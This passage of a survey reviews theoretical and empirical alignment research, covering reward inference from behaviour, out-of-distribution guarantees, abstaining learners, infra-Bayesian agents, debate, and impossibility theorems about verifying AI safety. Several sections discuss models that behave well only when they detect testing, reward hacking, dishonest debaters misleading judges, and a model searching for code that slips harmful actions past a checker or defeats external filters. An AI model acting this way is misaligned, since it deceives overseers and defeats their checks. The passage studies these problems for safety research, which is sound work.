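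Every reward function fits every policy, since some planner ignores the rewards and produces the policy anyway. The assistant also can't guarantee that Ann's loss will be small. With rewards between −1 and 1, she could lose 2 each morning if it always brings the wrong drink. If it tosses a coin, she loses at most 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

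Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to resolve. If a man turns left out of his house and left leads to a bakery, he may want bread or he may simply like turning left. If the bakery moves, we can find out by seeing which way he turns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that observing a person in two environments is enough to determine their rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. But the proof assumes that we know how the person turns rewards into choices, and we don't know that about Ann.

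### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories are possible, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the rewards.

Suppose the shortest program for Ann's whole policy is a million bits long, and that simple instructions such as "apply this planner to these rewards" take 100 bits. Adding that instruction to any correct explanation gives a program for her policy, so no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Adding "ignore the rewards and do this" to the program for her policy gives the indifferent explanation, which is about 1,000,100 bits long, almost as short as any explanation could be. An explanation in which Ann gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and maximises it, is only a little longer. Every explanation,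 including the true one, has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the rewards change sign and the planner minimises them.

The true explanation is probably longer than these. It has to include how strongly each bias affects Ann, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Her policy contains the resulting choices but no information about which are mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about which choices are mistakes, and even one person's judgment varies from one occasion to another.

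Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but state it only as a conjecture. They prove the result about opposites for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. That result alone means that an AI can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to give Ann what she wants or the exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

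### Which assumptions would?

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. They can't have learned to judge this from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans value and how they reason. An AI would need some of these assumptions too.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how few assumptions are enough to infer what a person wants. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This excludes many strange planners but not the anti-rational one, so they added a second assumption, either that people are close to optimal or that the AI knows what people want in some of the tasks. If the AI knows the rewards in some tasks, it can learn a person's biases there and use them to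 infer the rewards in the others.

They tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid with human-like biases. One agent would set off towards a large reward but stop at a smaller one on the way. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the gain was far smaller than the accuracy lost by imitating planning with a neural network instead of calculating plans exactly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, but it trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour.

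Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She calls, either because she wants to win money and is judging by the cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks from his confident manner that his hand is even better. Her call is therefore consistent with two exactly opposite goals. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are poor. This works only if we can tell what each part of the algorithm represents, and interpretability researchers face the same difficulty with neural networks.

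Developers of language models collect ratings and written instructions as well as observing what people do. This helps a great deal in practice, but the theorem still applies, because giving a rating is also behaviour. A rating reveals what someone wants only if we assume they are trying to report it and are reasonably good at doing so.

The same kind of uncertainty arises when people study an AI. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what people can infer about an agent's internal model of the world from its actions. The agent's behaviour usually fits several such models, which may lead to different actions once the environment changes.

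### Does good behaviour in training carry over?

Aaronson argued in his 2025 talk that, from a certain perspective, alignment is a problem of generalising beyond the training distribution. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never help build biological weapons. It may behave that way after release, or it may have said so only because it could tell it was being tested. We have hardly any theorems about what a model will do on prompts unlike those in its training, so we have little theory to help us tell the two cases apart.

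The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this puzzle in 1946 and later illustrated it with the invented word "grue", which in one version means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald found so far is also grue, so why do we expect emeralds to stay green? *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts this to AI with the word "saferous", meaning safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, the training examples fit "saferous" as well as they fit "safe".

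Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a partial answer in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. It might learn the rule we want, or it might learn a rule that swaps cats and dogs whenever that pixel isn't red. Both rules fit all the examples, and classical learning theory gives no reason to expect the first. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that a learner should prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features of the input. This preference favors the rule we want, because the other rule depends on an extra pixel.

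Suppose there are $n$ features, the correct labels depend on at most $k$ of them, and the learner considers only rules that use at most $k$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the possible rules on any $k$ features. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, for some constant $C$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that fits them all is then wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, even if the new cases come from a different distribution. The condition is that the two distributions match on the features that the correct labels depend on and on those that the learned rule uses. All other features can change in any way. Searching through many features is cheap because of the logarithm: with $k=10$, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term $k\log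 n$.

A second version relaxes the matching condition. If every reasonably likely combination of the relevant features in the new setting was at least a tenth as likely in training, about ten times as many examples are enough.

The condition on the learned rule's features limits the theorem's use against deception. One feature could be whether the model is being tested. If this is always true during training, a model that behaves well only when tested fits every example, but its rule uses a feature that changes on release, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. A preference for sparse rules counts against this model, since it needs one more feature than a model that is simply safe, but one more makes little difference if the learner may use thousands. To apply the theorem, developers would have to show that the model's behavior doesn't depend on signs of being tested, which takes them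 back to examining its weights.

Whether a rule counts as sparse also depends on how we describe the input. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" would need a date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by allowing rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, whichever combinations those are. A simple rule then stays simple if the features are mixed together, as they are in the first layer of a neural network. However, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm.

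They also ran an experiment with US census data. They trained a simple model on data from 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty controlled how many the model could use.

| Columns used | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
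| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Someone who tested only on Californians would see almost no difference between the last three models. This fits the theory, but it doesn't test the theorem, because Aaronson and colleagues didn't check whether the relevant columns had the same joint distribution in both states.

### Learning when not to answer

A learner can also get guarantees in unfamiliar conditions if it is allowed to decline to answer. In the earlier gauge example, all the training readings were between 400 and 1,000, and the machine then moved to a place with lower readings. A cautious learner could look at unlabelled readings from the new place and refuse to judge those below 400.

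In 2020 Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a model called PQ learning. The learner produces a rule and a selector that decides which cases the rule should handle. The selector may refuse at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases like those in training. In the new setting, the chance that the selector accepts a case and the rule gets it wrong must also be at most $\varepsilon$. TDS learning is a cruder model in which the learner either rejects the new setting altogether or accepts it and must be accurate there.

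Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient method for the cruder task can be turned into one for the finer task when nothing is known about the training distribution. When a TDS learner rejects a setting, it has detected some difference from training. Klivans and colleagues amplify these weak signals until they can divide all possible inputs into regions. In regions where the learner accepts, the new method uses the learner's rule. In regions that contain almost only new cases, it refuses to answer. The remaining regions contain almost no new cases, so mistakes there hardly matter.

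PQ learning is believed to be hard even for halfspaces, rules that draw one flat boundary between "yes" and "no", and by the equivalence TDS learning would be hard for them too. But Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for halfspaces that makes no assumptions about the training or test distribution. It works if the learner can first request labels for inputs of its choice, provided that those inputs could have occurred in training. This suggests that letting a model choose which questions people answer could help alignment more than collecting more answers.

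Other theorists have extended these methods. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a PQ learner for logical formulas that join several "and" clauses with "or". The learner is only somewhat slower than polynomial time, but it assumes that training inputs are uniformly random. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea to a series of actions, so that an agent imitating an expert can stop when its surroundings no longer respond as they did in training.

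These rules are all far simpler than a language model. The guarantees also allow a system to refuse nearly everything when the setting is nothing like training, which would be safe but not very useful. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of its research agenda, asks whether an oversight method could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee that people lose only a limited amount of value.

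### Many requirements instead of one goal

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest replacing a single training objective with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of failure, distribution of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving car, for example, could have one requirement about driving much as people do on ordinary roads and another about avoiding collisions in rare emergencies. Because the car must meet both thresholds, slightly better imitation on ordinary roads can't outweigh a disastrous response to emergencies, as it could with a single average score.

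Developers would train on some requirements and test on others drawn independently from the same source. Suppose failures are scored from 0 to 1, and a model misses more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1. By one of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorems, it has at most a 1% chance of passing a test with 922 random requirements and 35 examples of each. The test uses 32,270 examples in total, regardless of the model's size or complexity.

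They also show how to combine several models into one system that meets all the training requirements, if a single model could meet them with room to spare and ordinary training works well enough. They leave open when a system that meets the training requirements will also meet others. Their approach also applies PAC learning's assumption about examples to requirements, so the test requirements must come from the same distribution as the ones that matter later. If nobody thinks to write requirements about how a model behaves when it believes no one is watching, the sample won't include any.

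### When none of the learner's hypotheses is true

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, or at least a good approximation. This assumption is hard to satisfy for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and other machines, and so is more complicated than any model the agent could hold.

Kosoy's 2018 research agenda is largely about this problem. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn and plan under realistic limits, in which researchers could define alignment precisely and prove that a particular design achieves it. From 2020, she and Alexander Appel developed an approach called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability to each outcome. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best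 expected value under the worst distribution in the set:

$$\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_P[u(a)].$$

Suppose an agent must choose between holding a market outdoors or indoors. An outdoor market earns 10 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. An indoor market earns 5 either way. The agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. The worst case for the outdoor market is a 60% chance of rain, which gives it an expected value of 4, so the agent chooses the indoor market. A Bayesian who settled on 45% would expect 5.5 from the outdoor market and choose that.

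This helps in a complicated world because the agent doesn't have to describe all of it. The chance of rain can change from day to day for reasons the agent could never model, and its hypothesis is still true as long as the chance stays between 30% and 60%. A hypothesis can also describe only one part of the world.

The agent still has to learn which of its sets is right. Suppose it also considers it possible that the chance of rain is always between 10% and 30%. If that is true, an outdoor market earns at least 7 on average, so the agent should learn to hold its markets outdoors. Theorists measure the agent's regret, which is how far its earnings fall short of what the best action guarantees under the true set. That guarantee is 7 if the chance of rain is between 10% and 30%, and 5 if it is between 30% and 60%.

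Kosoy proved bounds on this regret for some families of repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy covered a much wider range of problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Their upper and lower bounds don't meet, but are close enough to determine for which problems average regret shrinks as a power of the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy did not address how much computation the agent would need.

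Computation is the main gap between this theory and a usable system. UK AISI wants guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware of leading AI companies. It asks for a way to express hypotheses that treats simpler ones as more likely and lets an agent plan in polynomial time. It cites two of Kosoy's ideas as possible starting points, but lists the question among those for which it knows of no earlier work.

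The approach still assumes that the world fits one of the agent's sets, though this is weaker than the assumption it replaces. Larger sets make the assumption more likely to hold but make the agent more timid. If the chance of rain could be anything from 0% to 100%, the outdoor market has a guaranteed value of zero, so the agent would choose an indoor market even if it earned almost nothing.

### Can debaters learn what convinces the judge?

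The debate theorems assume that the debaters already play well. UK AISI notes that such guarantees hold only if training brings the debaters close enough to that level of play. Lechner and colleagues therefore study debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know how the judge reaches her verdicts.

In each round, the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and debates the answer with the Responder, and then the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a class of possible judges but not which one they have, and they never see the correct answers. Even an honest verdict can be misleading, because the judge may side with a wrong answer if the Responder argues badly. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

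Lechner and colleagues first show that telling debaters to win isn't enough. A Responder who faces a perfect Proposer loses every round whatever he says, so every strategy is equally good for him when judged by its worst case, including one that never challenges anything. In an example with one question and four possible judges, this leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of rounds on average. They suggest counting only the defeats the Responder could have avoided, which is his regret. The expected number of wrong answers in the same example is then at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

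Minimising regret can also fail. In another example, the judge always gives the correct verdict on one special question, whatever the debaters say. The answer to each of infinitely many other questions is "no", but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge, so he may lose half the time. Doing well on the special question doesn't improve this worst case, so a Proposer who answers that question at random every time, ignoring past verdicts, still counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in all $T$ rounds, he is wrong about $T/2$ times, while two debaters who cooperate to find the right answer are wrong at most once.

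Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opponents can't learn, but the theorem doesn't show that. A Proposer who remembered the first verdict on the special question would also be wrong at most once, and his worst case would be no worse. The example shows only that opponents can meet this standard without learning.

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, $d$, as the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of questions and verdicts forces on the best deterministic strategy, if every verdict is consistent with one judge in the class. They then ask what happens if $k$ of the verdicts are wrong.

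One of their examples has a single question and $4d$ possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says so, or it is "yes" and exactly one of the arguments convinces her. With $d=10$ there are 40 arguments. The debaters can try two per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" while they do this, they make 10 mistakes. If the judge wrongly says "no" the first five times she hears the convincing argument, the debaters have to try every argument six times, so they need 120 rounds and make 60 mistakes.

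No strategy can do much better. For every $d$, Lechner and colleagues construct a class of judges for which $k$ wrong verdicts cause at least a constant times $dk$ mistakes ($\Omega(dk)$). Their randomised strategy makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average for any class of judges, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees the correct label after each guess, copes much better with errors. If $L$ is the number of mistakes that the worst case can force when all labels are right, then $k$ wrong labels raise the total to only

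$$k + O\!\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right).$$

Over a long run, the learner's error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. In debate, the error rate can stay $d$ times that share, up to a constant.

Errors can do harm even when they occur at random. In a third example, three of the four possible pairs of arguments on each question lead the judge to the right verdict, and the debaters can't tell which three. If she makes no other errors, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if she also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever they argue, her verdicts are right with probability $\frac23\times\frac34=\frac12$, so they contain no information. In ordinary online learning with a third of the labels wrong, a majority vote would soon find the answer.

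Lechner and colleagues built these classes of judges for their proofs, and human judges may be much easier to learn. Their results still give developers a reason to measure how often judges are wrong before using verdicts as training feedback. The results also suggest training debaters to cooperate, but it is hard to see how. Cooperating debaters try to minimise wrong answers, and developers can't reward them for this if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Developers would instead have to trust both debaters to want the right answer, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

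## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Most of the limits described so far apply to a particular method, such as debate with a black-box judge or learning goals from behaviour alone. Several papers claim more broadly that no method can align advanced AI or verify that it is aligned. Many of their theorems are textbook results applied to AI, so the main question is how much follows from them.

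### A program that does the opposite

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar proof works for safety. Suppose a company had a checker that could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever delete the company's files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the checker outputs "safe", and otherwise does nothing. Either output would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

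Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied it to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Even with a judge function that classifies any given output as acceptable or not, no algorithm can decide, for every possible AI model, whether all its outputs are acceptable.

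A program's safety can be hard to determine even if the program doesn't refer to itself. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture up to $4\times10^{18}$ but have not proved it, so testing has not yet shown whether the program is safe.

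Some rules are harder to check than others. If a program breaks a ban on some action, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate that anyone can check by running the program that long. Pérez-Acle proved that no system of certificates covers all the programs that obey the ban without also covering some that break it. For the rule "answer every request eventually", neither obedience nor disobedience always has a certificate. Watching a program run can't settle whether it obeys, since it may ignore a request after answering a million others, or answer one after a year of silence.

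### Designers choose which programs to build

These theorems concern checkers that have to handle every program. They don't show that any particular program is impossible to check. If a program contains no instruction that can delete files, for example, a checker can confirm this from the code. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, and combining them in ways that preserve those properties, instead of verifying an arbitrary model afterwards.

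An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops, and in principle developers could test it on every input of a given length. But there are about $10^{96}$ possible messages of 40 eight-bit characters, which is too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on each output instead, and replacing any output that fails with a harmless default. They acknowledge that defining the judge function would be the main difficulty.

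Any program with a time limit can be checked, but not always quickly. Pérez-Acle proved that if programs may run for $T$ steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly $T$ steps on some program. If it were much faster, a program could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what it predicts. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. The theorem doesn't rule out using a sandbox, but a sandbox helps only if software can recognise the forbidden action.

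Another option is to reject whatever the checker can't settle. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core if a tool called the eBPF verifier can prove them safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle proved that every checker of this kind must. For any checker of $n$ bits that never approves an unsafe program, there is a safe program of about $n$ bits that it doesn't approve. The program in the proof searches for a certificate of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. It never finds one, so it searches forever and does nothing else. This program has no practical use, and the theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs a checker has to reject.

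Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar limit by measuring a case's complexity as the length of the shortest program that describes it. No fixed verifier can certify every compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity. But complexity alone doesn't make a program hard to check. For example, a program that prints a million random digits and stops is very complex by this measure but obviously harmless. Hasan recommends that systems come with proofs for individual cases, which the theorem allows.

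In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to Melo and colleagues' solution because an advanced AI could rewrite itself. Checking one finite machine is possible in principle, but no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

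That conclusion doesn't follow. A program that prints 1, rewrites itself to print 2, then to print 3, and so on, never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never delete a file. Developers could also allow only those rewrites that come with a checkable proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. Those sacrifices might be very large, but we can't infer their size from undecidability.

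Melo and colleagues are right that designers can avoid the halting problem, but nobody knows how to build a capable language model from proven parts. Developers train their models instead, and they can't yet prove much about the resulting models. This serious obstacle comes from a gap in current knowledge, not from Rice's theorem.

### How much would people and AI systems have to communicate?

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026; first posted in February 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. Its model has $N$ agents, including people and AI systems, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of some task a score between 0 and 1. In a hospital, for example, the states could be the conditions a patient might be in, and an objective could score how well a treatment would work in each. The agents start with different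 beliefs and different private information.

The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for each objective, every two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. In the basic version, the agents are perfectly rational, communicate without noise and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi reasons that if even these agents need a lot of communication to agree, real people and machines will need at least as much.

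The most general theorem states that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication needs at least

$$\Omega\!\left(MN^2\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$$

bits. If we set the unknown constant to 1, use logarithms to base 2 and choose $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bound gives these figures:

| Objectives | Agents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66 million |
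| 1,000,000 | 2 | 27 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 66 billion |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The table doesn't support this for any number of values that a person could list. With a million objectives, two agents would need to exchange only about three megabytes. Communication becomes impossible only if the number of objectives is astronomical. For example, if people needed a separate objective for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts, there would be $2^{100}$ objectives, and two agents would have to exchange about $3\times10^{31}$ bits. The theorem doesn't show that human values require that many objectives.

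A second bound is more worrying because it depends on the number of states, $D$. It applies when each bit of a message can shift beliefs by only a limited factor and the agents first work out a common prior (a shared set of starting probabilities). If their original beliefs are a distance $\nu$ apart, they need on the order of $MN^2(D\nu+\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ bits. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states, so agreeing on even a single objective would be infeasible.

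But this cost comes from constructing the common prior. The first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), cites a result of Aaronson's that two agents who already share a prior need only on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, that is about 1,000 messages, again ignoring the constant. Nayebi's general bound, which covers every method of communication, doesn't include $D$, so some other method might avoid most of the cost.

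Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need about $10^{10^{13}}$ steps to roughly agree on a single objective while appearing perfectly rational. This is an upper bound for one particular protocol, so it doesn't rule out a faster protocol or even show that this one is always so slow.

The paper also states that reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its developers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable". The proof constructs a disagreement about an event so rare that agents who learn only by sampling would need an exponential number of samples to find it. This is a weakness of testing, but it doesn't apply to methods that learn about rare events in other ways, such as ARC's attempts to estimate their probability from a network's weights.

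### Five values instead of all of them

Nayebi's own advice is to agree on a small set of values and to concentrate testing on the situations where failure would do the most harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes such a set for corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, the assistant should:

1. wait for human approval before it acts;
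2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid actions that permanently close off future options;
5. do its task well.

Each value has its own score, and the weights are set so that lower-ranked values can't outweigh approval. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so acting without approval lowers the assistant's total by 20 points. The most it could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 12 + 5 + 2, or 19. An assistant that maximises its total score will therefore wait.

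With five objectives, the first bound is small, but there are still as many states as before. The assistant has to recognise a lie or an irreversible action in every situation it meets. Nayebi acknowledges that learning to score these values accurately is the main remaining problem. The number of objectives also depends on how people divide up their values. A single score for how good a situation is counts as one objective even if it reflects thousands of considerations, so a set of values can be complex even when $M$ is small.

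Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that a hacker has altered, will ever misbehave. The same paper states that a randomised algorithm can quickly determine whether the probability of misbehaviour over a limited number of steps is exactly zero. This seems too strong. An agent could pick random values for the variables of a formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast check would also solve satisfiability. Repeated short tests can usefully show that misbehaviour is uncommon, but not that it is impossible.

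### Does *The Alignment Trap* find a contradiction?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that aligning AI through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules of good behaviour. But Yao says that teaching a model a rule takes a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone who already had the complete rule could supply.

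This last step is wrong. People can label pictures of cats without being able to define a cat. In the gauge example from the first section, 1,773 labelled readings were enough, and nobody had to know the limits in advance. The learner isn't perfect, and its guarantee fails if conditions change. Those are good reasons to worry about safety, but they aren't a contradiction.

Yao supports the argument with five mathematical "pillars". The pillar from complexity theory is that verifying a policy's safety on every input is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. The agent that guesses at a formula illustrates why. According to the abstract, the result holds "even for non-zero error tolerances", but the theorem requires the tolerance to be below a policy's smallest possible non-zero error rate, which is the same as allowing no errors. For 100-bit inputs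 that are all equally likely, the tolerance has to be below $2^{-100}$.

Larger tolerances are much easier to check. If a model fails on more than 1% of inputs, it has less than a 1% chance of passing all 459 of 459 random tests. For a tolerance of one in a billion, which Yao gives as a requirement, reaching the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion tests. That would be expensive, and it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone can recognise a failure. But it would take far less time than the check Yao warns of, which would last longer than the age of the universe.

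Yao's geometric pillar is the claim that safe policies have measure zero, so a policy chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. Yao compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target. But training doesn't choose policies at random, and members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers.

Yao also argues that safety rules contain too much incompressible information for any feasible network to store, but elsewhere calls safety "a highly compressible concept", which is nearly the opposite. The argument also relies on the claim that training for capability generally works against safety. That is largely an empirical question, and none of the paper's four core assumptions describes how training works. The complexity result supports the subtitle, *Complexity Barriers*, if "safe" means no errors on any input, but it doesn't support the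 claim that alignment is a trap with no way out.

### Can judgement sit outside the model?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter outside a model can be guaranteed to catch harmful prompts or answers for every model. They conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, so developers can't make a powerful but untrusted model safe with filters alone.

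Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts in which thieves stole more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to rely on filters alone against a capable attacker. The conclusion about intelligence and judgement is much broader than the theorem, which does not establish how well a filter would work on a model that nobody had built to defeat it.

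### A test for any impossibility theorem

A reader can test these arguments by applying the same reasoning to satisfiability, which is hard in the worst case even though software solves many practical formulas. If an argument about AI rests on the same kind of hardness, its theorem rules out a method that always works, but not one that works on the systems people build.

Hardness in the worst case matters much more when the person choosing the cases is looking for the worst one. A company scheduling its deliveries isn't trying to produce a difficult formula. But anyone can write a formula whose only solutions are the prime factors of RSA-2048, and no published method has solved that formula.

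Pérez-Acle's experiments show the same difference for program checking. One used 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the experiment, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Across all lengths, tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures leave out programs whose safety Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't determine, and some of those might misbehave much later. In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each on programs written to defeat it. Only one got them right, and it ran each program for the full time limit.

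AI systems could produce either kind of case. As with backdoors, ordinary training doesn't aim for the worst case, but a model trying to get harmful code past a checker could search for the code it handles worst.

It also matters whether the checker may decline to answer. A satisfiability solver can give up on a formula, and a developer can refuse to run a program that nobody has verified. For programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases, with no errors. A developer who rejected the rest would lose very little, but nobody has a comparable figure for programs as complex as a language model.

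## What happened when the ideas were tried on real models?

Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters play perfectly, or at least very well. Real language models often argue badly, and real judges sometimes accept their bad arguments. Researchers have therefore tested debate on questions whose answers they already know, so they can count the judge's mistakes. They have also tested single-prover systems and a way of marking AI-written text.

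### Debates about something the judge can't see

Irving and colleagues reported a first experiment in 2018, when language models could not yet hold an argument. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that the judge can't see. One names the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single pixels. After six pixels, the judge, a small neural network, decides which of the two digits fits better. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels, even though the dishonest debater could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% when they were random and 85.2% when the debaters chose them.

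Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a line. The liar also had to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

The debaters in this experiment were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so they came close to the perfect play that the theory assumes. But they knew more than the judge without having to reason better. They only revealed pixels, which can't be false, and made no arguments that could be broken down.

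Later experiments with language models also hid information from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. The judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters have read, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. The baseline is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. It stands in for ordinary training from human ratings, where nobody argues the other side.

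In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about stories they could not read, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, code, logic and images, mostly with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy but was little better than letting the judge answer alone. On the story questions, debate's advantage over consultancy also shrinks when the judge can read the story. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the gains came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking.

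Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) report in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that Kenton's group suspected debate had done poorly partly because nobody had trained the models for it. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed that training debaters made judges more accurate on the hidden-story task. Training consultants did not improve judges' accuracy.

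### When the judge can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues thought the usual baseline was too easy to beat, because a consultant often argues badly when it must defend an answer it disagrees with. In their experiments, a strong model writes its own answer and argues for it. In debates, a critic based on the same model also argues for or against that answer. A weaker judge is given the problem, the answer and the arguments, and labels the answer right or wrong.

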